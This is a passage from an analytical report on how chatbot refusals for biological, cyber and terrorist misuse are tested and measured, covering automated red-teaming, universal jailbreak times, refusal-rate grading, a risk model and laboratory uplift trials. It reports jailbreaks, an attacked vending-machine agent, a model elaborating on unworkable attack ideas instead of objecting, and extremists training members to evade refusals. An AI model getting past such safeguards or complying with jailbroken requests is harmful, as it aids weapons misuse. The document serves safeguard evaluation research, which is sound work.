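If the experts instead used an ordinary account on the public product, the result is considerably worse for the developer. Not only did the chatbot's refusal fail, but the developer's monitoring would also have missed thousands of suspicious prompts or reacted too slowly to stop them. The 2025 arrangement makes it easy to believe that the experts had some other kind of access, but it involved one company and took place a year earlier, so it isn't conclusive.

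It is also unclear which method AISI used in May. AISI had announced an automated attack on the best-defended AI systems in February 2026, but no public source says that it used this attack.

### What defenders gain from automation

Developers use the same kind of software on their own models. They have an advantage over outside attackers because they can run it before release and then change the model.

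The first benefit is coverage, because software can try many more kinds of attack on many more tasks than people can. Human red-teaming takes a lot of time to organise, and OpenAI argues that it can't keep pace with new models or produce enough varied examples. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that intensive automated red-teaming found universal jailbreaks, which the company then used to improve the safeguards around GPT-5.6.

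Automated attacks can also reveal problems in a working product. OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack an AI-run vending machine in its own office, after GPT-Red had practiced on a simulated copy. It got the machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and to cancel another customer's order. These failures are fairly harmless, and OpenAI was lucky to find them with its own software.

After a developer changes a safeguard, software can repeat every old attack to see whether any works again. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, using the jailbreaks from its earlier testing periods, and also began new rounds with its latest attacking software. This repetition is tedious for people, and close to impossible when failures are rare. If a fix is meant to reduce the chance of a harmful answer from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts in a row without a failure to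 be 95% confident that the fix had worked.

A fixed list of old attacks can still mislead a developer, because a model may resist all of them and remain weak against a new one. Anthropic therefore uses adaptive attackers as well. Results also depend on which attacks are on the list. Anthropic's system card reports a failure rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card reports 27.0% for the same model on a larger Gray Swan set, and 8.5% for Astra.

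Another OpenAI test scores the model on repeated attempts. Attacking software converses with the model and adapts to its answers, and OpenAI counts the model as safe over n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. This standard is much stricter than an average over single attempts. A model with an independent 1% chance of failing each attempt would average 99% safe, but would pass a test of 100 attempts only 37% of the time.

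Successful attacks can also become training data, which may be their most valuable use. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks before any outsider could try them on the model. An early version of GPT-Red had found a type of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but it succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 0.05% of the time.

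That last figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because OpenAI had trained it against the same attacker. The better results for GPT-6 Astra are more convincing because they include attackers that OpenAI kept out of training. The training also leaves the developer with a very effective attack tool. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that the public can't use it.

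### What still needs experts

An automated attacker works towards whatever goal its owners set. For a weapons question, setting a sensible goal takes people who know which information is dangerous and which is commonly found in textbooks. Without them, the software may collect thousands of alarming but useless replies and miss a dull-looking one that would help someone make a weapon.

Experts are also needed to assess the replies that get through. A checker can compare a reply with written criteria, but those criteria may leave out the detail that makes the instructions fail. The institute's team for the 2025 tests included both people who knew how to attack AI systems and biosecurity specialists, and neither group could easily have done the other's job.

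People can also notice weaknesses that nobody thought to include in the automated test. While testing OpenAI's complete products, the institute's team found places where harmful material could enter or leave without passing through the moderation system. A program that attacked only the model would have missed these, however many prompts it sent. OpenAI still uses human and outside red-teamers alongside GPT-Red, even though the software did much better than people in their direct comparison.

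## How testers measure the strength of a refusal

A red team that gets a harmful answer from a chatbot has shown that the safeguards can fail, but not how strong they are. To judge their strength, testers can count how many harmful requests the chatbot answers, either at the first attempt or within a set number of attempts. They can also record how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. A chatbot can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

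### Counting harmful answers

A red team's minimum goal is to get a single harmful answer. One success proves that the safeguards don't always hold, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot answers every time or once in 100,000 attempts. If the team gets no harmful answer, the chatbot may be well defended or the team may lack skill.

The share of harmful requests that a chatbot answers is more informative, and testers can use it to compare models, but the result depends heavily on which requests they choose. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, did far better on biology prompts from real use than on the hardest artificial ones. The measure also gives every request the same weight, so a chatbot that refuses 99 minor requests and answers one that would help somebody kill thousands of people has a refusal rate of 99%.

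Testers can instead allow a fixed number of attempts at each request and report the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer. This more closely resembles an attack by someone persistent. Two such rates are comparable only if the testers allowed the same number of attempts. The measure also leaves out the effort each attempt takes. With automated software and no account bans, the 900th attempt takes almost no effort, but a member of the public might need several new accounts to make that many attempts.

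### Grading the answers

All of these counts depend on someone deciding what a harmful answer is. The crudest method is to check whether the reply contains a refusal. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) shows how badly this method can overcount refusals. The organisation is a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. In a pilot test published in July 2026, it put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models. The models fully refused 57% of the time. Another 15% of replies opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, which the organisation calls "hedged compliance". A grader that checked only the first sentence would have recorded a refusal rate of 72%.

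The opposite mistake is to count every reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that 32% of the queries in the pilot produced usable information. Since 43% of replies were not full refusals, about a quarter of that 43% gave an attacker little of use.

To judge how useful a chatbot's reply is, a grader needs something to compare it with. For the pilot, Tech Against Terrorism had software run the equivalent web searches and gather what a competent person could find in a similar time. According to *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on the pilot, graders then scored how much the chatbot's reply added. This is a sensible way to answer the objection that everything is already on the internet, but poor searches make the chatbot look more dangerous than it is.

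*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different comparison, grading each reply from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. This isolates the effect of the safeguards. If the underlying model is wrong about biology, a jailbroken reply that is equally wrong still scores 1. A score of 1 therefore means that the safeguards did not reduce the help given, whether or not the reply is dangerous.

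Graders can also use a list of what a good answer must contain. AISI does this when it tests how well models write laboratory instructions, which measures ability rather than safeguards. An automated judge, helped by two grading models, scores each set of instructions from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means at least one essential part is missing. AISI checked the scale by having people try some of the instructions in a laboratory. It still describes checking automated graders as a significant part of its work on methods, so a percentage from such a grader is less exact than it looks.

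### Universal jailbreaks and expert hours

Somebody planning an attack would probably need help with many problems, so a jailbreak that works on only one question would soon stop being useful. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a procedure, either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into an input that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give. AISI's looser definition requires the attack to work across a range of malicious requests to a given model. Under both definitions, "universal" describes the range of requests, so a universal jailbreak for one chatbot may not work on another.

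Suppose a project needs answers to 300 harmful questions and each jailbreak takes seven hours to find. An attacker would need 2,100 hours to find a separate jailbreak for every question, but only seven to find a universal jailbreak that works on all of them.

The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested. Since finding one doesn't distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones, the institute also measures how long its experts take to find it.

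Expert hours are an imperfect measure because they depend on who the experts are, what they already know about the system, what tools they have and how lucky they get. The count can also leave out earlier work. If one researcher spends a month finding a jailbreak and publishes it, the next can apply it in minutes, even though the safeguards haven't changed. Automation makes the hours harder to count, because a program that runs in an afternoon may have taken weeks to write.

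### The institute's results from December 2025

The institute published its Frontier AI Trends Report on 18 December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Until then, it had shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It had evaluated more than 30 models by then.

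AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It reports that they reliably extracted forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The jailbreaks therefore did not impair the models enough to make their answers worthless.

The report compares two leading systems that their developers released six months apart. The institute looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier system. The later system took more than seven hours, and the experts had to develop a new jailbreak. The institute calls this a 40-fold difference and expects that a novice would take far longer.

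The later system was clearly harder to break, but the 40-fold figure compares only two systems, so it isn't a rate of progress for the industry. Part of the difference also comes from which jailbreaks were already public. If somebody had posted a working jailbreak for the later system the day before, an expert might have needed only minutes to break it too. The institute warns that the results measure whether the model complied, not whether the information was accurate or a novice could use it.

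Other comparisons in the report don't show steady improvement. Among very recent systems, some fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours. The topic mattered just as much. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the institute's red team, says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. A developer can therefore publish accurate and impressive results for biology while users post embarrassing answers from the same model on other subjects.

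The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard set of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them, and found that more capable models aren't reliably better protected. The R² was 0.097, which means that a straight-line relationship between the two measures accounts for 9.7% of the variation in attack success. This is equivalent to a weak correlation of about 0.31.

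This result may not hold for biology. The competition covered many kinds of malicious request, but developers such as OpenAI put their heaviest biological safeguards on their most capable models, so capability and protection could well be more closely linked within biology.

The institute doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. Models with any given ability tend to get cheaper to build, so dangerous abilities eventually reach developers with weak safeguards. The institute thinks strong safeguards on the leading systems can delay misuse and give governments and others time to prepare. If delay is the purpose, the hours needed to break a safeguard are a more natural measure than the percentage of requests refused, although a few hours of expert work is a short delay.

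### Six hours for hacking tips

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in the institute's 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. It also worked when the model was acting as an agent over several steps. OpenAI had supplied the requests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The jailbreak therefore may not work on requests outside OpenAI's list.

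OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The institute couldn't check how well the final version worked because the version it received was misconfigured. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the earlier safeguards.

The Times was probably describing this test when it reported that the red team had coaxed hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The developer, the subject and the time all match, though the reporters don't name the model. They also mention only "hacking tips", which sounds like much less than a jailbreak that worked on every request.

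| Source | System | Subject | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, December 2025 | Earlier of two leading systems | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| AISI, December 2025 | Later of the two | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| *State of Jailbreaks* | One model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| *State of Jailbreaks* | The same model | Other harmful subjects | About 10 minutes |
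| The Decoder, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber misuse | 6 hours |

OpenAI has put a lot of work into its cyber safeguards, and they may have caught up with its biological ones, but the table isn't enough to show this. Its figures come from different systems, and the six hours could be either elapsed time or the combined working time of several people. The figures also have no bearing on the anthrax test, which concerned another subject and, as far as outsiders know, may have involved another company's chatbot.

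Some systems will attempt certain requests without a jailbreak, so testers would have no expert hours to count. *Guardrails Under Test* describes how the institute and its American counterpart jointly evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws.

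### Many models, fixed questions

The institute's red team attacks one system until an attack succeeds, whereas Tech Against Terrorism puts the same questions to many models. In October 2026, it published a much larger test than its July pilot. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that the organisation rated more than 130 models on hundreds of requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make, and that three in five failed. In some requests, the supposed user openly declared an intention to cause mass harm.

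A model failed if it gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scored below 90 out of 100 on the organisation's benchmark. A model with an excellent average therefore still failed if it gave one such answer, whereas it would have passed on its average alone.

But the rule also makes the failure rate depend on the length of the test. A model with an independent 1% chance of giving a complete answer to each mass-casualty question would fail 10% of the time on a test with 10 such questions and 63% of the time on a test with 100. The three-in-five figure is useful for comparing models that faced the same questions, but it isn't the chance that a terrorist would get help from a typical chatbot.

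The failure rate also depends on which models are tested. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that every model that had gone through "abliteration", a process that removes the ability to refuse, failed, so including more of these models would have raised the overall rate. The testers had good reason to include some, since they counted more than 29,000 repositories advertising uncensored or unprotected models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. But the three-in-five figure may not apply to ordinary commercial chatbots.

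One comparison in the October test avoids this problem because it uses the same model before and after a change. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, originally scored 97 out of 100 and scored about 3 after abliteration. The original score is therefore almost useless for predicting what a determined person could get from a downloaded copy.

The original model might still be vulnerable to jailbreaks despite its score of 97. Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, eventually answered every harmful request in Schaeffer and colleagues' data under repeated attack, though the questions were different.

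The July pilot deliberately put little pressure on refusals. Testers asked each question once, in English, without a jailbreak. They covered only 26 of about 150 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organisation had identified. The organisation calls its results a lower bound, which is fair for how models respond to persistent attackers. The averages are not a lower bound for the chatbots most people use, because 23 of the 27 models were open-weight, and two of those, which the testers had chosen for having no safeguards, complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

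The pilot also shows how much a refusal rate depends on details of the test. Changing the reason the supposed user gave for a request, but not its technical content, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about several other kinds of weapon. Whether a model was open-weight did not determine its rank. Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from the United Arab Emirates, ranked safest.

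This kind of test is good at finding neglected subjects and careless developers, which a red team that spends a week on one system would miss. It is much worse at distinguishing between well-defended systems. Two chatbots might both refuse every plain question, but an expert might get past one's refusals in 10 minutes and need seven hours for the other.

### From effort to risk

A developer that knows how long its safeguards held still has to decide whether that was long enough. In early 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposed a five-step procedure for making that decision:

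1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers the developer has in mind.
2. List the safeguards, including any that keep dangerous users out altogether and any that keep the defences working over time.
3. Gather evidence, such as red-team results, tests on fixed sets of prompts and automated attacks, and have outsiders collect or check some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
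5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

The institute also wants developers to show this reasoning to outside reviewers and perhaps publish an edited version. Setting requirements in advance is probably the most useful step, because it stops a developer from choosing a convenient standard after seeing the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, for example, describes safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". Outsiders can't judge that claim unless they know how much risk OpenAI was prepared to accept.

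The principles don't include a threshold. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* discusses what developers should measure and what result would be good enough for a given level of risk. It introduces a paper by Clymer and colleagues, including Xander Davies, the head of the institute's red team. The paper sets out an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

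In the method of Clymer and colleagues, specialists first write a set of harmful requests representing the stages of a possible attack. Red-teamers then try to get the chatbot to answer them. Each red-teamer's results form a curve showing how many requests the chatbot had fulfilled after each amount of time, with replies graded on the scale from 0 to 1. The curve gives more information than a single number of hours. For example, if it rises steeply after a slow start, the red-teamer has probably found a universal jailbreak.

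Account bans would interrupt the main test, so testers study them separately. Nobody is banned during the main test, but testers are told when they would have been and take a time penalty. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long a banned user would need to regain access. This method would have helped with the institute's 2025 tests of OpenAI's systems, where bans were turned off and the testers triggered many flags.

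The authors then turn time into risk. In their example, the attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt means more than two weeks of work. Let a be the expected number of attempts per year and D the expected damage from a successful one. Let p(t) be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person spends time t on it, and f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to spend. The expected damage per year is

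R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success over all the people who try. The developer estimates R with the guarded chatbot and again with no chatbot, and the difference is the risk the chatbot adds.

Safeguards enter the model as delay. Suppose a novice can make Q requests a day to an unguarded chatbot, so r requests take r/Q days. If getting r requests past the safeguards takes an extra time E(r), then

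p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

A person who gets the same answers has the same chance of success with or without safeguards, but getting them takes longer with safeguards, and some people give up first.

In an invented example, ten people a year make an attempt. Each needs 300 answers, and anyone who gets them all has a 5% chance of success. At 10 answers a day, the work takes 30 days with an unguarded chatbot, and eight of the ten persist, so the expected number of successes is 0.4 a year. Safeguards add 20 days, and only four people persist for the full 50, which lowers the expected number to 0.2. With no chatbot, the work takes 100 days and only one person persists, so the expected number is 0.05. The unguarded chatbot therefore adds 0.35 expected successes a year, and the guarded one adds 0.15. If a novice could get past the safeguards with a single seven-hour search for a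 universal jailbreak, the guarded chatbot would add nearly as much risk as the unguarded one.

Such an estimate is cautious only if the red-teamers are better at evading safeguards than the novices they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring people with a record of breaking safeguards, paying them well for success and avoiding anyone with a financial stake in the developer. They also want testing to continue after release, because many more people will then be looking for jailbreaks. In one simulation with example values, the risk crossed the danger threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer that responded within a month would have been in time.

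The authors call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, such as that time is the only thing a chatbot changes. Nobody has good figures for how many people attempt biological attacks or when they give up, and the model's result can vary enormously depending on the guesses used. The method is also hard to apply when an attacker could do great harm with only a few answers, because the safeguards could add little delay and the developer would have little time to react. Writing the guesses down is still useful because other people can then dispute them.

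### The anthrax test on these measures

The May demonstration meets the lowest of these standards, a single harmful answer. It shows that the experts could make one system answer a request it had refused, under whatever conditions they were working in. The reporters don't mention the same method working on any other request, so the jailbreak may have been universal or limited to that question.

The article gives no success rate, and readers can't calculate one because it gives neither the exact number of attempts nor the number of harmful answers. It doesn't give the total effort either, and the time the experts had put into the algorithm beforehand could matter more than the hours they spent that day. The test would be a single point on one of Clymer and colleagues' curves, representing one request fulfilled after an unknown amount of time.

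The result also can't be compared with anything. The same team might have broken a rival chatbot in 10 minutes or failed after a week, and an earlier version of this one might have answered without any attack software. Given the institute's record, another success was to be expected, so the time it took would have been more informative.

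## What such an answer would be worth to an attacker

The Times article supports only the claim that the chatbot answered. Readers who see a headline about a chatbot giving instructions for making anthrax may also conclude that the answer was correct, that a novice could use it, and that it gave more help than other sources would have, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A specialist can check whether an answer is correct, but researchers have to watch novices attempt a harmless task to find out whether they could use such answers. They also need a second group to do the same task without the chatbot, so they can tell whether it helps. The difference between the two groups' results is called uplift.

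AISI warns that "Model compliance may not be indicative of risk". The models it jailbroke stayed nearly as accurate as unguarded ones. The anthrax answer was therefore probably about as good as the underlying model could give, but nobody outside the test knows how good that was.

### The institute's own evidence

AISI had people without expertise write a protocol, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for a virology task. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol of those who had only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

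AISI reports that the AI group had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible protocol, but it doesn't give either group's success rate. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and comparing them can make an effect sound larger than it is. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have, or 3.4 times as many. If half of the internet group had succeeded, about 82% of the AI group would have, or 1.6 times as many.

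Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* restated this as "almost five times more likely" and added that AISI had tested the capability in a real laboratory. But AISI used the laboratory to check its scoring scale, not to test whether the non-experts could have carried out what they wrote.

AISI also asked models what to do about experiments that had gone wrong. Human experts scored 44%, and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%. By late 2025, every leading model that AISI tested beat the experts. Models had also begun to beat them on questions that included photographs, which matters because a beginner may not know how to describe a problem in words. The scores measure only the advice, and the person in the lab still has to notice the problem and carry out the fix.

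AISI's most direct evidence about laboratory work is a short statement that in its internal studies, novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (tasks that involve handling physical samples) with a model's help. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but this may be because more diligent novices both asked more questions and worked more carefully. AISI gives no numbers and mentions no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these novices would have succeeded without the model.

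### Novices in a laboratory

A comparison group matters a great deal. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together stood in for a longer piece of virology work. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

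The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) achieved. If AI had raised the odds by a factor of 4.7, as it did for AISI's written protocols, about 19 people in the AI group would have finished.

This result rules out a very large effect much better than a modest one, because so few people finished. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

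Other results suggested a modest benefit. When the researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It met the standard among people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less reliable because it leaves out those who gave up.

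Specialists had expected a different outcome. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the median forecaster predicted 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the organisers say the trial gives them "some confidence there was not a large effect".

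A much smaller trial, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), points the other way. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab attempted a three-day task with harmless bacteria. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI had made no difference, chance alone would have put at least three of the four successful people in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck. The researchers call the trial a pilot and don't claim statistical significance.

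During the preparations, volunteers could talk to an earlier version of ChatGPT and show it things on video. It kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

### Plans on paper

Computer-based trials are cheaper, safer and more common than laboratory trials. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to about 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16. Novices with AI did better than experts with only the internet on three of the four problem sets with expert scores.

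AI made no measurable difference on one long problem, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. They suspect that AI would have helped most with finding the right source, which was no longer necessary. If so, a chatbot is worth less to somebody who already has good references.

Developers have mostly tested written plans too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial on people. In that trial, groups of eight to ten had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards. An outside firm graded the plans. With groups this small, two or three unusually able people can change the result.

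Amazon later ran a far larger trial, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In it, 527 non-experts played attackers and wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a search engine, some used an unreleased model, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had contributed to. Amazon counted uplift as "material" only if, for both new and revised plans, the model improved the same score significantly and by at least a tenth of the scale.

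By this standard, the model gave no material uplift in biology, where 139 people took part, although specialists rated the instructions in 19% of the AI-assisted plans as expert level. A model can therefore sometimes write like an expert without making the average person's plan much better. The standard is strict, however, so a smaller benefit could have gone uncounted. The model did give material uplift in the radiological part of the trial, and Amazon says it retrained and retested the model until the effect fell below the threshold.

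Gupta and colleagues also list earlier results, which are mixed. In 2024, the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between teams that planned a biological attack with AI and teams that used only the internet, but the models were from the summer of 2023. Anthropic reported null results in 2024 and 2025, but also a 2.53-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview described two further trials, this time with biologists who had doctorates but no weapons expertise. In one, they had 16 hours to write a complete virology protocol. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, against 6.6 with an older Claude model, and were significantly better than those of the internet-only group. But the best protocol written with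 either model still had two critical errors, so none would have worked.

In the other trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic attack. Graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Some participants proposed ideas that could not work, and the model elaborated on them instead of objecting.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
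| AISI | Non-experts | Written protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol with AI |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Problems on a computer | About 17% correct with AI, 5% without |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 non-experts (biology only) | Written attack plan | No material uplift |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 28 biologists with doctorates | Written protocol | Fewer critical errors with AI, but no complete protocol |
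| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Laboratory work | 3 of 5 succeeded with AI, 1 of 5 without |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without |

### Why a better plan may not mean better work

Part of the difference between written and practical results comes from the scoring. A grader can give a protocol with two serious errors a higher mark than one with six, but both fail in the lab. Written tests can therefore show a large uplift that makes no difference to the practical outcome.

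The answer's worth also depends on the user. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in most biology tests for AI, using the right technical terms. A novice may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. Anthropic saw this in September 2026 when people tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for weapons risks. Some of the figures the model supplied proved to be guesses. Testers who knew how to challenge it tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward.

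Text is also a poor way to teach some skills. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The participants may also have used AI badly. They had only four hours of training in it, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. In the computer-based trial, the models working alone often beat the novices using them. Better-trained users might have got more out of the same models. But people in the Active Site trial who used AI more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. This is some evidence against the idea that they just needed to ask more questions, and it is hard to square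 with AISI's report that heavier users did better.

### How much protection hands-on skill still gives

Many biosecurity researchers think a lack of practical skill stops most would-be attackers. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still counts it as a significant barrier. Anthropic likewise warns that even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap between having the protocol and carrying it out.

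The Active Site trial is the best evidence for this view. More than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core tasks, with or without AI, even though they worked in easier conditions than an attacker would. They had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, were paid for their time and did not need to work in secret. They also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project.

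Others think AI is weakening this barrier, and the same trial partly supports them. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it without AI, and more did with it. Some hands-on skills may therefore be easier to learn alone than specialists assumed.

Small improvements can also compound over a long project. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with an independent 60% chance of success. The chance of completing all ten is about 0.6%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the chance of completing the project rises to about 2.8%, which is still low but more than four times as high. A trial with 153 people could easily miss a change of that size.

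The age of the evidence is probably the strongest reason for caution. Neither laboratory trial used a model released after August 2025, and the chatbot in the anthrax test may well have been newer. Models have since improved at biology, they can interpret photographs, and some AI systems can plan and run experiments with laboratory equipment. Anthropic mentions further work on laboratory skills, as does Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but Reflection describes its own laboratory trials as at an early stage.

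The trials support the first view for complete novices using the models of mid-2025, but they offer little reassurance about anyone else. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience of biology changed the benefit, although nearly all of their participants had very little experience. Some of the experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One added that this might be an illusion, since people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field.

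Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. It applies the stronger safeguards as if the model could.

### Compared with what?

An answer is worth little to an attacker who could get the same thing elsewhere, so the measured uplift depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Most of the trials compare it with the internet without AI, and Anthropic compares it with the tools available in 2023. These comparisons are suited to measuring what AI as a whole has changed. To find out what releasing one more model would add, Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, which anyone could already download. Its trial was small, used only written plans, and gave no statistically significant result.

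If an open-weight model without safeguards would have answered the anthrax question equally well, getting past a chatbot's safeguards gained an attacker very little, even if the answer was far better than anything a search engine would find. If the chatbot was much more capable than any model people could download, its safeguards were protecting something valuable.

The computer-based trial also suggests that an attacker might not need thousands of automated prompts. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The figure is worrying, but it somewhat overstates the weakness of the safeguards. The problems were dual-use, so a legitimate student might also ask about them, and some participants may have been refused without mentioning it. The models were also from 2025, and some developers have since strengthened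 their biological safeguards.

### Violent groups that use chatbots

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Boko Haram, the jihadist group based in Nigeria, was reportedly training its members to jailbreak chatbots, or get around their refusals. They added that some former members had said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons, and that jailbroken models might already be able to help with these.

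The account comes from a study by Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, which the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS International. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the interviews took place in 2025 and 2026.

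According to HSToday's summary, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, former members said that both of the group's main factions used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to plan attacks, maintain weapons and design explosive devices. They described training sessions between 2023 and 2025 in which foreign operatives linked to Islamic State taught selected commanders how to write prompts and jailbreak the systems. Each faction had a dedicated AI unit, which ASIS International puts at five to 20 people. Lower-ranking fighters generally passed their questions to these units.

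When a chatbot refused, trained users tried to work around the refusal, asked their outside trainers for help or moved to another account. The study, as quoted by ADF Magazine, called these restrictions "manageable rather than prohibitive". A group with several accounts and outside support can keep using chatbots after bans that would stop one person.

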